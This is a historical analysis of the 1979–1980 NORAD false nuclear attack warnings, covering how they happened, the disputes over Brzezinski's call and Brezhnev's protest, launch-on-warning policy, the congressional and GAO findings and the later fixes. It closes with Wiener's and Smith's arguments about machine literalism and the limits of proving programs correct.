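Later versions go further than Gates's account, in which Brzezinski was about to call the President. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says he was about to recommend immediate nuclear retaliation. UPI describes him as preparing to scramble SAC himself, although he was not in the military chain of command.

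Gates gives no date for the call in the passage. He blames exercise tapes that somebody had put into the computer, which suggests November 1979, and the Archive dates the call to 9 November. His other details can be compared with each of the alarms.

| Alarm | Time in Washington | Missiles reported | Odom's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | 4 a.m. | 1 | On the conference call |
| 9 November 1979 | Morning; exact time uncertain | More than 200 SLBMs; 1,400 missiles in all | Wrote about it afterwards |
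| 14 March 1980 | 9:32 p.m. | 2 to 4, all real | Wrote about it the next day |
| 3 June 1980 | About 2:26 a.m. | 2, then 200, then 2,020 | Monitored the conference call |
| 6 June 1980 | 3:38 p.m. | 2,000 | Wrote about it the same day |
| Gates's account | 3 a.m. | 250, then 2,200 | Telephoned Brzezinski three times |

The alarm of 3 June 1980 best fits Brzezinski's account. It came at the right time of night, and SAC's first large count was 200, with a separate count of 2,020 minutes later. These add up to 2,220, close to the figure he remembered. The Archive's 2020 collection also quotes Odom as saying he had monitored the conference call "last night" and found it "eerie", and in the White House note of 6 June Odom dates that call to the early morning of 3 June.

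The case for 9 November is weaker. The first missile count from that day is about right, but three telephone calls, with Brzezinski waiting between them, would have had to fit into the six or eight minutes before officers dismissed the warning. In the papers that Odom prepared on 21 November, neither his note nor the covering memorandum to Carter mentions a night-time call. The memorandum does refer to an earlier memorandum from Brzezinski to Carter, which might have mentioned the call. The Archive suspects that officials were hiding the call when they told reporters that the warning had not seemed urgent enough to notify senior leaders, but if Brzezinski received it in June 1980, there was no such call for them to hide.

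Even if the story is dated to 3 June, its most dramatic part is hard to accept. The NMCC would probably have connected Odom when the threat assessment conference began, as it had in October 1979, and by then NORAD had declared the information false. Odom's remark about monitoring the call also raises a doubt. If he wrote it to Brzezinski, who received most of his notes on these alarms, it would be an odd thing to tell him after telephoning him three times that night.

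The most likely explanation is that Brzezinski did receive an alarming call on 3 June, and that he or Gates later combined it with the test data from November. The only evidence that Brzezinski came within a minute of calling Carter is his own recollection, as Gates retold it. If he had called, Carter would have learned of a reported attack that NORAD was already rejecting. Carter did not see a fact sheet about the alarm until the morning of 5 June, according to the National Security Archive's copy.

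### What did Washington tell Moscow and its allies?

The Soviet government complained about the November alarm within days. Leonid Brezhnev's message to Carter is usually dated 14 November 1979, but Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reported on 13 November that Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin had delivered it that day. The message was the sixth item in his evening report, which began with the American hostages in Iran.

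Brezhnev wrote that a false signal of nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In the full text, published by the National Security Archive, he objected particularly to reports that nobody had told the President or the Secretary of Defense. He wrote that the world could be on the edge of a precipice without American leaders knowing it. He wanted such errors excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He also pointed out that people, not the computer, had made the decisions that followed.

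Carter's advisers disagreed about whether Brezhnev's concern was genuine. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message the start of a propaganda campaign. The Soviet news agency TASS had just published similar criticism, and NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Europe. Odom had drafted a sharp reply. Pentagon officials thought another draft, by Gates, was much too soft. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, opposed sending any reply, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside Odom's summary of Shulman's argument.

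Shulman objected in a memorandum of 16 November, also published by the National Security Archive. He asked whether Americans would not worry too if a Soviet false alarm sent a dozen planes into the air. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also noticed that the procedures for an all-out attack did not include telling the Secretary of State. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten" stuff and suggested a simpler one that called Brezhnev's concern understandable, explained that the press reports were incomplete and agreed that there should be no errors.

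Vance approved the sharper reply by mistake and then did not want to reopen the matter, so a State Department official delivered it to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control, but did not respond to his point that there should be no errors. The Soviet government answered on 19 December that it had acted out of "profound and natural concern", not to start a polemic.

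Moscow's concern could have been sincere even if Odom was right that the Soviets saw a political opportunity. Brezhnev was correct that nobody had informed Carter or Brown at the time.

Washington briefed its NATO allies before replying to Moscow because it feared that the alarm might weaken support for the new missiles, which it called "theater nuclear forces" (TNF). *TNF* (1979), a State Department cable of 28 November, gave diplomats talking points about the incident. These gave the cause of the false warning correctly but attributed the fighters' take-off to "an alert prior to that time".

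Sagan read this as referring to an earlier alert, which had not occurred. But "that time" could also mean the moment when officers confirmed that the data were false, in which case the alert would be the false alarm itself. Either way, an ally hearing the briefing could easily have missed that NORAD sent up fighters because of test data. The talking points also omit the President's airborne command post.

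### Could each side's precautions have alarmed the other?

After the June alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials about the danger of a chain reaction in which Soviet officers might detect American aircraft preparing for war and put their own forces on alert. American sensors might then detect the Soviet alert, which would seem to confirm the false warning. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule this out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had a system as secure as the American one.

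Such a chain would have needed time and something the other side could see. In November 1979, few aircraft took off and the warning was over within minutes. In June 1980, the bombers stayed on the ground, where Soviet observers would have struggled to notice that their engines were running. Blue Eagle, the Pacific airborne command post, was easier to detect because it stayed in the air for several hours, but one aircraft was weak evidence of an attack.

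The published documents record Soviet complaints but no Soviet military reaction. Brezhnev referred only to "reports" and repeated details from American newspapers, so he may have learned of the November alarm from the press. The Archive leaves open whether Soviet intelligence had already detected it. In June 1980, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Dobrynin asked American officials about the new alarms. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie assured Dobrynin that human judgement prevented a danger of war.

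Soviet commanders were probably also less able to fire quickly on a warning than they later became. According to the Archive's 2019 collection, they did not consider launching on warning realistic in the late 1960s and early 1970s because their warning systems were not good enough. It had become more plausible by the early 1980s. However, Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented, and an alert could have been dangerous even without a plan to launch on warning.

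The two governments had a procedure for emergency messages. They agreed on a secret protocol in September 1976, and it took effect the following March. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes the protocol as an update to their hotline arrangements. Brezhnev relied on press reports, which suggests that Washington did not use the procedure to explain the November alarm.

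### Did launch on warning remove a safeguard?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" as launching after detecting an attack but before the first warhead arrives. Launch on warning is meant to save land-based missiles that Soviet warheads might otherwise destroy in their silos. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

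Harold Brown had seen advantages in the possibility of launching under attack as early as 1970. A Soviet planner could not count on destroying American missiles that might already have left, so an attack on them would look riskier. As Secretary of Defense, Brown supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the nuclear war plan. He first favoured using only land-based missiles, but the Strategic Air Command later persuaded him to include bombers and submarine missiles. The option was in the plan by the time of the 1979 alarm.

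RAND, a defence research organisation, calculated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President decided to launch them. If satellites gave 27 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack, that would leave about 20 minutes to assess the warning, reach the President and get his decision. The November alarm would have used six to eight of those minutes, and the formal assessment on 3 June about 15. The threat assessment conference that day ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time real ICBMs launched at the start would have landed.

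According to the National Security Archive, Odom objected in the autumn of 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to show that the missile fields were under attack. He also thought that the retaliatory missiles might hit silos the Soviet Union had already emptied, and that their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving in a later strike. He recommended cancelling the option. Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official who did not oppose nuclear weapons, had warned that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

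Bruce Blair, who had practised launch on warning as a Minuteman officer in the early 1970s, believed that adding launch under attack to the war plan had weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Under a policy of riding out an attack, nuclear explosions on American territory would provide that confirmation. A test tape or faulty chip can make missiles appear on a screen but cannot cause an explosion. With launch under attack, the President would have to judge the evidence before any explosion occurred, so a convincing false alarm could do much more harm.

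Blair also qualified the claim that only the President could order an attack. Some senior commanders had instructions giving them nuclear authority in advance. According to Blair, they had to wait until an attack was confirmed, but not until it had caused massive destruction. SAC called this delayed response "launch under attack." Nothing in the accounts of 1979 and 1980 suggests that any commander considered using this authority.

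The alarms support part of Blair's case. False reports of a large attack could reach command posts while the war plan contained an option to respond before impact. But the alarms do not show that anyone was about to use that option, because officers checked the sensors quickly enough to reject the reports. Odom, who was close to the events, still thought the margin was too small. After the second June alarm, he urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to move policy away from a short-warning response. He wanted forces that could survive a large attack and respond when the President chose, instead of in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

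### Have writers exaggerated the danger?

In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Peter Huessy calls the claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping land-based missiles, is responding to William Perry, who later became Secretary of Defense and argued for scrapping those missiles. Huessy's main evidence is Hart and Goldwater's finding that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. He adds that in nearly 40 years of seminars on nuclear policy, he had met nobody who knew of a President being asked to consider using a nuclear weapon because of a warning.

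Huessy also argues that the United States would need confirmation from two kinds of sensor and would ride out an attack in almost any circumstances. Bombers and submarines make retaliation certain enough that it need not be immediate. He recommends a report by Matthew Costlow of the National Institute for Public Policy as one of the few serious assessments of the subject.

Huessy says that the alarms ended well short of a launch, and the sequence of conferences strongly supports him. His argument is also a good answer to some popular accounts. In November 1979 the officers decided that there was no attack, and they never asked the President whether to retaliate, but the Union of Concerned Scientists describes leaders who "decided against retaliation" after six minutes.

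Huessy is less convincing about policy. He relies on a 1999 statement by Robert Bell, a White House official, that the United States had never had a launch-on-warning strategy. That may be true if "strategy" means an intention to rely on it, but launch under attack was an option in the war plan. Ronald Reagan's later directive kept the same distinction, saying that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but that Soviet planners should remain uncertain about what it would do. Huessy's claim that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack is also about rules, and it doesn't show how officers would have applied them in a severe crisis. Sagan thought they might have been quicker to send up bombers, or do worse.

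Missing records limit what either side can prove. Several lines of Odom's June 1980 recommendations remain secret, including most of a passage about an "option" he opposed, probably launch under attack. When the National Security Archive published its 2012 collection, NORAD's full report on the November 1979 alarm was still awaiting a decision on declassification. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning* describes a search for records of the 3 June 1980 alarm. Most agencies denied having any, and after more than two years the National Archives had supplied 38 pages. Blair wrote a study of command problems and launch on warning for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, but the Pentagon classified it so highly that the National Security Archive has been unable to find a copy.

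## What did Congress and its auditors find, and what was changed?

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded in October 1980 that the warning system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised its false data. GAO and a House committee focused more on the system's underlying weaknesses, which they blamed on unsuitable computers and divided management. NORAD soon corrected the specific faults behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Replacing the computers took far longer, and false warnings continued in the meantime.

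### What did the senators investigate?

John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked for the inquiry on 20 June 1980. Hart visited the NMCC and NORAD, while committee staff went to SAC's headquarters and interviewed officials in the Pentagon. Hart and Goldwater submitted classified and unclassified versions of their report on 9 October.

They concentrated on the alarms of 3 and 6 June and covered the November 1979 alarm only in a short list entry. They therefore based their verdict mainly on a fault that produced random numbers, which officers could recognise as false more easily than the realistic simulated attack of 1979.

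Some of Carter's staff wanted the White House to investigate too. His domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, thought a study of accidental nuclear war might help politically by showing that the White House was in charge. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, advised against it, preferring to keep the subject in the Pentagon, "where it belongs". He argued that the Defense Department had already done a large study, and that a new one could lead to "debates we cannot win" about weaknesses in command and communications.

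### Why did they say the system had worked?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. They argued that "in a real sense the total system worked properly" because people had judged the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They expected more false alarms and thought the country would have to rely on the operators' collective judgement to deal with them.

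GAO took a darker view but offered little evidence for it. Its auditors wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Bowsher, the head of GAO, told a House subcommittee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985). Neither statement included an example of a reaction that had nearly happened.

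The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts decided that the data were wrong. They gave no example, but Atlantic Command's mistaken report of SLBMs on 3 June would be one, since it came about 13 minutes after NORAD formally rejected the warning.

They were concerned that a real attack might begin during such confusion. If stray data appeared first, staff might still be looking for the faulty equipment when real missiles appeared on the same screens. Officers therefore had to recognise a false alarm quickly while remaining able to recognise a real attack.

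This led Senators Hart and Goldwater to ask whether training gave controllers the right balance between following checklists and using their own judgement. In a real attack, officers under great pressure would need procedures prepared in advance, but nobody could write a checklist for every combination of faults and missiles. The senators did not answer the question. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was then studying 427M's procedures and how its operators and machines worked together.

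### Who was in charge of the equipment?

The senators called the management of the warning system one of their more disturbing findings. Four Air Force commands shared it:

| Command | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Strategic Air Command | Managing, operating and maintaining the sensors |
| Air Force Communications Command | Communications and electronics |
| Aerospace Defense Command, the American part of NORAD | Running the Cheyenne Mountain command post and interpreting the data |
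| Air Force Systems Command | Developing new equipment |

According to Hart and Goldwater, this arrangement was a by-product of cuts in air defence. The Air Force had greatly reduced its air defences over the previous decade, and Congress had pressed it to shrink the Aerospace Defense Command's headquarters. Responsibility for missile warning was dispersed in the process, although warning had become more important. NORAD's commander still had operational control of the whole system but did not manage most of the equipment.

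The senators found no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms. They nevertheless asked the Secretary of Defense to study putting one commander in charge of managing equipment and money, and to report by 1 March 1981. SAC was one obvious candidate, but the senators wanted to keep judging whether an attack was under way separate from responding to it, so SAC could have taken over the equipment but not NORAD's assessment of the data.

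### Did the rules for buying computers cause the trouble?

The senators' other main complaint was that the Air Force had to buy warning computers under the same rules as computers for payroll and leave records. The Brooks Act of 1965 gave the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, sole authority to buy computers for federal agencies.

The Air Force first had to approve the requirement, which usually took six to nine months. GSA then took another six to nine months to delegate its authority, and the purchase itself took one to five years. GSA had recently added a study of whether automation was feasible, even for work that computers already did.

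A typical improvement to the warning system took five to seven years, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that the equipment was usually obsolete before anyone used it. They also thought the rules favoured the cheapest acceptable machine over the best one. They recommended exempting the missile-warning system from GSA's procedures, and noted that NASA, the FBI and two intelligence agencies already had such authority.

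Jack Brooks, the congressman the law was named after, chaired the House Committee on Government Operations. In December 1980 he asked GAO to investigate, and wrote that senators had alluded in their report to the purchasing process as one of the primary causes of the failures. This overstated the senators' position, because they had blamed the June alarms on a chip and treated purchasing as a long-term problem.

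GAO reported in May 1981 that it could find no connection between the purchasing rules and either the alarms or the delays to 427M. Its main evidence was a comparison with a typical computer upgrade:

| Stage | Typical upgrade | 427M |
|---|---|---|
| From the first request to the contract | 34 months | 34 months |
| From the contract to initial operation | 30 months | 121 months |
| Total | 64 months | 155 months |

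The 427M total assumes that the system would reach initial operational capability in November 1981, as planned. Nearly all the delay came after the Air Force awarded the contract, so slow purchasing was not the main cause.

The comparison is weaker as a defence of the purchasing rules in general. 427M bypassed both of the Air Force's usual methods of buying computers because the Joint Chiefs had told NORAD to use standard machines. Its 34 months are therefore a poor guide to how long NORAD would have needed to buy suitable computers through open competition. GAO's typical figure of 64 months, more than five years, also fits the senators' complaint that upgrades were slow.

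The two inquiries interpreted NORAD's purchase of a new test facility differently. NORAD got approval for it in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. Hart and Goldwater considered this proof that warning computers needed a faster process, while GAO cited it as a case where GSA had delegated its authority under the existing law. GAO saw no need for a general exemption, since NORAD would not finish working out its requirements for new computers for another two years.

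### What did GAO blame instead?

GAO blamed fragmented management and the requirement to use computers from the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS). The extra programming needed to make those computers respond quickly cost NORAD nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software resources. The computers that tracked satellites also lacked computing power, so NORAD had to use less accurate calculations for most of the more than 4,000 objects in space.

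NORAD's commander asked the Air Force three times, without success, to move the programme office or its manager from Massachusetts to Colorado Springs. When the Air Force finally moved programme management in 1975, it left contract management behind. An independent review in 1977 recommended one central contracting manager, but the Air Force did not appoint one. NORAD took over the remaining contracts in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack appeared on its screens.

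The Air Force's Inspector General, Lieutenant General Howard Leaf, agreed with much of this in September 1980. He judged nine sensor and command-centre programmes by whether they met their users' needs and counted only two as failures. One was 427M, which was $80 million to $100 million over budget and more than three years late.

Late and expensive computers do not necessarily produce false alarms, and GAO attributed these alarms to mistakes in procedure and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. The requirement to use WWMCCS computers probably contributed indirectly to the November 1979 alarm, because it delayed 427M and left programmers testing unfinished software on a system that NORAD was already using. The requirement has no comparable link to the failed chip of June 1980.

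GAO's history of the alarms also contains some mistakes. It lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June that apparently never took place. It also attributes the alarm of 15 March 1980 to the Mount Hebo radar, although its own list correctly connects that radar with the alarm of 3 October 1979.

### What came out of the House hearings?

Brooks held hearings on 19 and 20 May 1981. In testimony summarised in GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), the auditors said the Pentagon had tried to "force-fit user requirements to a particular type of equipment". They thought this had become its usual practice when buying computers.

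Richard DeLauer, the new Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, brought a duplicate of the failed circuit board when he testified (House Committee on Government Operations, *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981). He agreed with Brooks that the purchasing process had not caused the June alarms and attributed them to "a failure of a chip."

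In his written testimony, DeLauer quoted a June 1980 Pentagon press release that located the fault more precisely. The multiplexer contained a minicomputer, but the failure was on the board connecting it to the communications line. The data therefore went wrong after the main computers had processed them, just before they left NORAD. This supports GAO's distinction between the alarms and the problems with WWMCCS computers.

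Some newspaper reports blurred the distinction between WWMCCS and missile warning. *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, published in June 1981, reported officials' claims that WWMCCS had failed in every military crisis of the previous decade. DeLauer had told the committee that NORAD's only connection with WWMCCS data processing was having bought the same hardware. The two organisations had developed their software separately, so a failure elsewhere in WWMCCS did not necessarily mean that missile warning had failed.

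Brooks and DeLauer agreed that buying computers took too long. Brooks cited a study in which one request for purchasing authority might need 135 signatures inside the Defense Department and take up to seven years. DeLauer later corrected the figure, saying the request had passed through 168 hands, but he warned against treating one case as typical. Brooks saw the signatures as evidence that the Pentagon's paperwork, not the law he had sponsored, caused the delay.

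After the hearings, the committee issued a report in 1982, *NORAD Computer Systems Are Dangerously Obsolete*. According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'*, the committee was encouraged by NORAD's efforts to correct the immediate causes of the alarms, but warned that similar mishaps could occur because the computers were obsolete, poorly managed and unable to cope with their daily workload. It accused the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force of stalling.

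The committee was also worried about missing a real attack. Fluctuations in the power supply could scramble warning data or shut down the computers. A GAO official told the news agency that lightning storms had disabled the computers, and that one failure had lasted more than 12 hours. NORAD needed a better backup power supply but had made little progress towards getting one, partly because Congress had cut the money from the 1982 budget.

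### How did NORAD correct the faults?

By October 1980 NORAD and the other commands had made or begun the main corrections:

| Weakness | Correction |
|---|---|
| Programmers tested software on the live warning system | NORAD set up a separate test facility in Colorado Springs |
| The filler message had places for missile numbers | A new message reported only the condition of the line |
| A fault could change a message after the main computers had processed the data | New programs compared the outgoing message with the original data, and NORAD added stronger error checks |
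| NORAD could not see what it was sending | NORAD added a display of outgoing messages and an alarm for any that reported missiles |
| Staff needed to telephone another post to question a warning | The command posts kept a secure voice line open |
| SAC alerted its bomber crews on any indication of an attack | SAC's duty officer usually had to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data first |

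The test facility dealt with the danger exposed in November 1979. It reproduced the functions of 427M but had no physical or electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain, so simulated missiles could not appear on the live screens. It began limited operation on 29 September 1980 and cost $16 million.

The new filler message also made the alarm on outgoing warnings possible. Because routine messages no longer looked like attack warnings, the alarm could alert NORAD's staff as soon as a message with missile numbers went out.

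GAO also reported that NORAD's commander now had to approve every missile warning before it went out. In November 1979 the computers had sent the false warning to other headquarters before anyone at NORAD could assess it. The approval step would cause some delay if an attack was real.

The rules for the bombers took a few attempts to settle. According to Gerald Dinneen's progress report to Brown, a message on 12 June clarified the new warning procedures for several commands' directors of operations. The next day the Joint Chiefs' director of operations held a conference call about them with command directors at SAC and other headquarters. Under the revised procedures, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC was not to raise its readiness until NORAD had expressed confidence in its system or direct sensor data had arrived. SAC would therefore no longer raise its readiness solely because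 of a false count on a screen supplied only by NORAD.

The senators described SAC's new instruction as an interim change that applied "under most conditions". It made a computer fault less likely to send crews to their aircraft, but also used up some of the few minutes the bombers had to escape. The loss of time was probably small, because SAC already received data directly from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars.

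In October 1980, a team of outside experts unanimously agreed that the corrections were adequate. Brown allowed NORAD to return 427M to normal operation on 6 November, in place of the backup computer NORAD had used since June. DeLauer told Congress the following May that the system and its new safeguards had worked flawlessly since then.

The Air Force also changed how it managed the system, though less completely than the senators had wanted. It set up a group of generals to oversee missile warning and, in January 1981, an office at the Aerospace Defense Command responsible for making all the parts work together. NORAD's commander gained control of the command's own computer purchases.

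### Which changes lasted?

By 1985 several of the broader problems were under control. Bowsher told Congress that the Joint Chiefs had released the warning system from the WWMCCS requirement in August 1981, three years after GAO first recommended it. NORAD had also added ways to route data around the communications computers, so their failure would no longer disable the whole system. An uninterruptible power supply was due in November 1985. Until then, a commercial power failure could leave the computers without electricity for five or six minutes.

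But NORAD was still using the WWMCCS computers. The Air Force had promised replacements by 1987, and Bowsher had now heard that they would not be ready until at least 1992. The House committee had asked for quarterly progress reports to Congress. The Defense Department considered these "a little much for us to do", and GAO found no evidence that the department was sending them.

The new check on bomber alerts had another problem. NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts did not process data in exactly the same way, so they could assess an attack differently even when given the same information. The Air Force had known this since 1980 but had resolved only about half the differences by 1985. A mismatch between two displays might therefore result from a fault at NORAD, as it had in June 1980, or just from a difference in processing. GAO's *ADP Replacement for Warning and Assessment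 System Still Years Away* (1986) warned that such mismatches could briefly confuse officers about the size of an attack.

The old equipment was also becoming harder to maintain. According to GAO, the manufacturer of the NOVA computers that controlled NORAD's warning displays no longer supplied spare parts, so NORAD made its own or took them from retired machines. Many software changes took 18 to 24 months because the programs for different tasks depended on one another, and each change could disrupt something else.

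Replacement of the computers continued to fall behind schedule. According to GAO's *Better Management Required to Resolve NORAD Integration Deficiencies* (1989), the Air Force had worked for almost eight years on five modernisation programmes without bringing any phase of them into operation. GAO's *Modernization Costs for NORAD Computers Understated* used Air Force records from September 1990 to calculate that a complete system would cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had reported to Congress. The Air Force had also postponed some requirements to keep the programme within its short-term budget and schedule.

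False warnings also continued. In July 1980 Brown had warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" could someday cause a false alert, according to the National Security Archive. In 1985 Bowsher told Congress that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the earlier alarms but that "false events have not stopped". His public testimony does not give their number or causes, so it does not show whether any of the old faults had returned.

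Bruce Blair, who wrote about the warning system in the early 1990s, also believed that failures had continued after 1980, but said they had not led to alert measures like those of 3 and 6 June. If he was right, the new rules on alerting the bombers may have helped, or the later failures may have been easier to recognise.

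## Did the alarms bear out fears of machine literalism and speed?

Five months before Thule's radar picked up the Moon, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might follow their instructions literally when people meant something else, and might act too fast for anyone to stop them. The false alarms support the first fear better than the second. In 1960 and 1979 the warning computers correctly processed data that had nothing to do with an attack, but their instructions did not distinguish it from signs of a real one. The speed of the missiles, more than that of the computers, left people little time to respond.

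### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener taught at MIT and had written *Cybernetics*, a well-known book on control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people will always control a machine because they built it. One of his examples was an IBM program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

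Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes exactly as worded. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, which could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. He also imagined a computer that learned military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the computer might choose a policy that would win under those rules but destroy the country.

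Wiener's second concern was that people and machines work on different time scales. Criticising a machine's action is useless if the criticism comes too late, as when a driver reacts only after the car has hit a wall. The danger was greatest when an action was both fast and irrevocable. In that case, he wrote, people had better be sure they had given the machine "the purpose which we really desire".

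Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in Science on 16 September, 19 days before the Thule alarm. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from an occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

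Samuel (1962) continued to deny in *Artificial Intelligence* that artificial intelligence was a threat to man. In later comments on Wiener's work, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation an "obsession".

Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about whether the way machines worked was reassuring. Samuel thought a machine's output could always be traced to human instructions, while Wiener worried that people might not understand what their instructions implied until the damage was done.

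### What would count as evidence?

Wiener wrote about machines in general, so his fears need narrower definitions before the alarms can count for or against them.

Literalism means that a machine does what its instructions say even when its makers meant something else. A false alarm is evidence of literalism only if the equipment worked and its instructions caused the warning. If breakdowns also counted, no false alarm could be evidence against the idea.

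The fear about speed is that a machine will act before people can learn enough to stop it, and that they will then be unable to undo what it has done. A false warning that reaches a screen in a fraction of a second does not bear out this fear if officers still have time to reject it.

### Did the instructions cause the alarms?

| Alarm | What the equipment did | What its makers wanted | Did the equipment work as built? |
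|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Reported the Moon as a possible missile | Warnings of missiles only | Yes |
| November 1979 | Processed simulated launches as real reports | Warnings based on live sensor data only | The live software did; the test equipment may not have |
| May and June 1980 | Showed stray digits in a line check as missiles | A check that the line worked | No |

The Moon alarm is the clearest case of literalism. Thule's radar detected a real object, and its computers applied rules that did not allow for the Moon. But the computers' literal processing also produced the best evidence that the alarm was false, because they predicted no points of impact.

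Borning writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that nobody had thought about the Moon when specifying how the system should act. This may be too strong, because engineers at Lincoln Laboratory already knew that the Moon returned radar echoes. They may not have realised that the echoes could trigger Thule's alarm, or the people writing the requirements may never have heard about them. Either way, the program did not account for the echoes.

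Literalism explains only part of the November 1979 alarm, since a malfunction may have let the simulated attack into the live system. The live software then handled the simulated data as it had been programmed to handle reports of missiles. Its programmers wanted it to respond to sensors, but it evidently accepted any message in the right form.

Marking the data as a test would have helped only if the mark was correct. In the satellite test of March 1980, a single switch in the wrong position made test data pass as real.

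Borning blames the November alarm on an operator who connected the test computer to the live system, but NORAD's inquiry did not establish that. Even if Borning is right, the operator's mistake does not explain why the software accepted the test computer's data.

The chip suspected in the June 1980 false alarms failed to follow its instructions, rather than following them literally, so it falls under the exception Samuel made for malfunctions. The design of the filler message was a separate fault. Because the message had the form of an attack report, the displays showed a stray digit as a missile count.

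The June alarms required both a hardware failure and bad design, and Borning describes them as a combination of the two. He adds that one could call the whole problem a design error, because such critical data should have had error checks.

Harold Brown's 1978 list of false alarms for President Carter gives a slightly wider sample. Literalism fits about half of the causes he described, in which the system reported real objects as a possible attack, though the descriptions are too short for a firm count. It does not fit the two alarms that reached the highest level, which came from a staff mistake and a hardware fault.

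Samuel could fairly have pointed out that no machine showed a will of its own in any of these cases. But tracing an output back to its instructions was harder than his reply suggests. NORAD tried for four months after the November 1979 false alarm and failed.

### Why a correct program could still mistake the Moon for a missile

In the 1980s the Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on "program verification", which means mathematically proving that a program is correct. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that such a proof could not have prevented the Moon alarm. Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox who also taught philosophy at Stanford, prepared the paper for a Budapest symposium on unintentional nuclear war.

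Smith's argument starts from the fact that nobody can describe the whole world to a computer. Programmers have to work with a model, which includes some features of the world and leaves out the rest. Some traffic lights, for example, detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them. Their model works for cars, but a bicycle may contain too little metal to change the signal. Smith accepted that models must leave things out, because one that included everything would be too complicated to use. The omissions cause trouble because the computer acts in the real world, where the omitted things still exist.

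Using this model, programmers can write a specification, which describes the result they want, and a program, which gives the steps for producing it. A proof of correctness shows that any system following the program will satisfy the specification. It does not show that the specification or the program fits the world, or that the specified result is what people want.

Smith illustrates this with a program for splitting a number into two factors. The specification might be:

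given a number *C*, produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*

Given 14, the program could return 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification, although the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer adds a rule that neither answer may be 1, the program could return −1 and −14. Someone could prove both versions correct, though both would be useless. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since the proof only compares two descriptions.

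The Moon alarm had the same structure. If the model left out the Moon, a specification and a program based on it would too. Mathematicians could have proved that the program matched the specification without noticing the omission.

Smith took his account of the alarm from newspaper reports that another author had collected. Some of its details are doubtful, including the story about Khrushchev's visit and the claim that an attempt to override the alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. But his argument depends only on a working system having mistaken the Moon for a threat, which the official histories confirm.

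He is less convincing when he defends the designers against the charge of carelessness. The Air Force had already asked for a system that would reject meteors, so a more careful review might have added the Moon. The Moon alarm has elements of both kinds of computer failure that Ladkin (1996) distinguishes in *Limiting Program Verification*, a response to Smith: those caused by human imprecision or carelessness, and subtler ones that people discovered only through experience.

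But careful designers would not have solved the whole problem. The Mount Hebo radar's software was supposed to distinguish falling space objects from missiles, but one such object probably caused the October 1979 alarm. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, later claimed that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements," as quoted in egdaylight's blog post on Smith's paper. The Moon alarm and the acceptance of test data in November 1979 support her claim, but the chip failure does not, because it was physical.

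Smith pointed out that a simulation also depends on a model. The test that NORAD was running in November 1979 could show whether 427M would handle the attack its programmers had imagined, but not whether a real attack would look like that or whether some harmless object would look like an attack.

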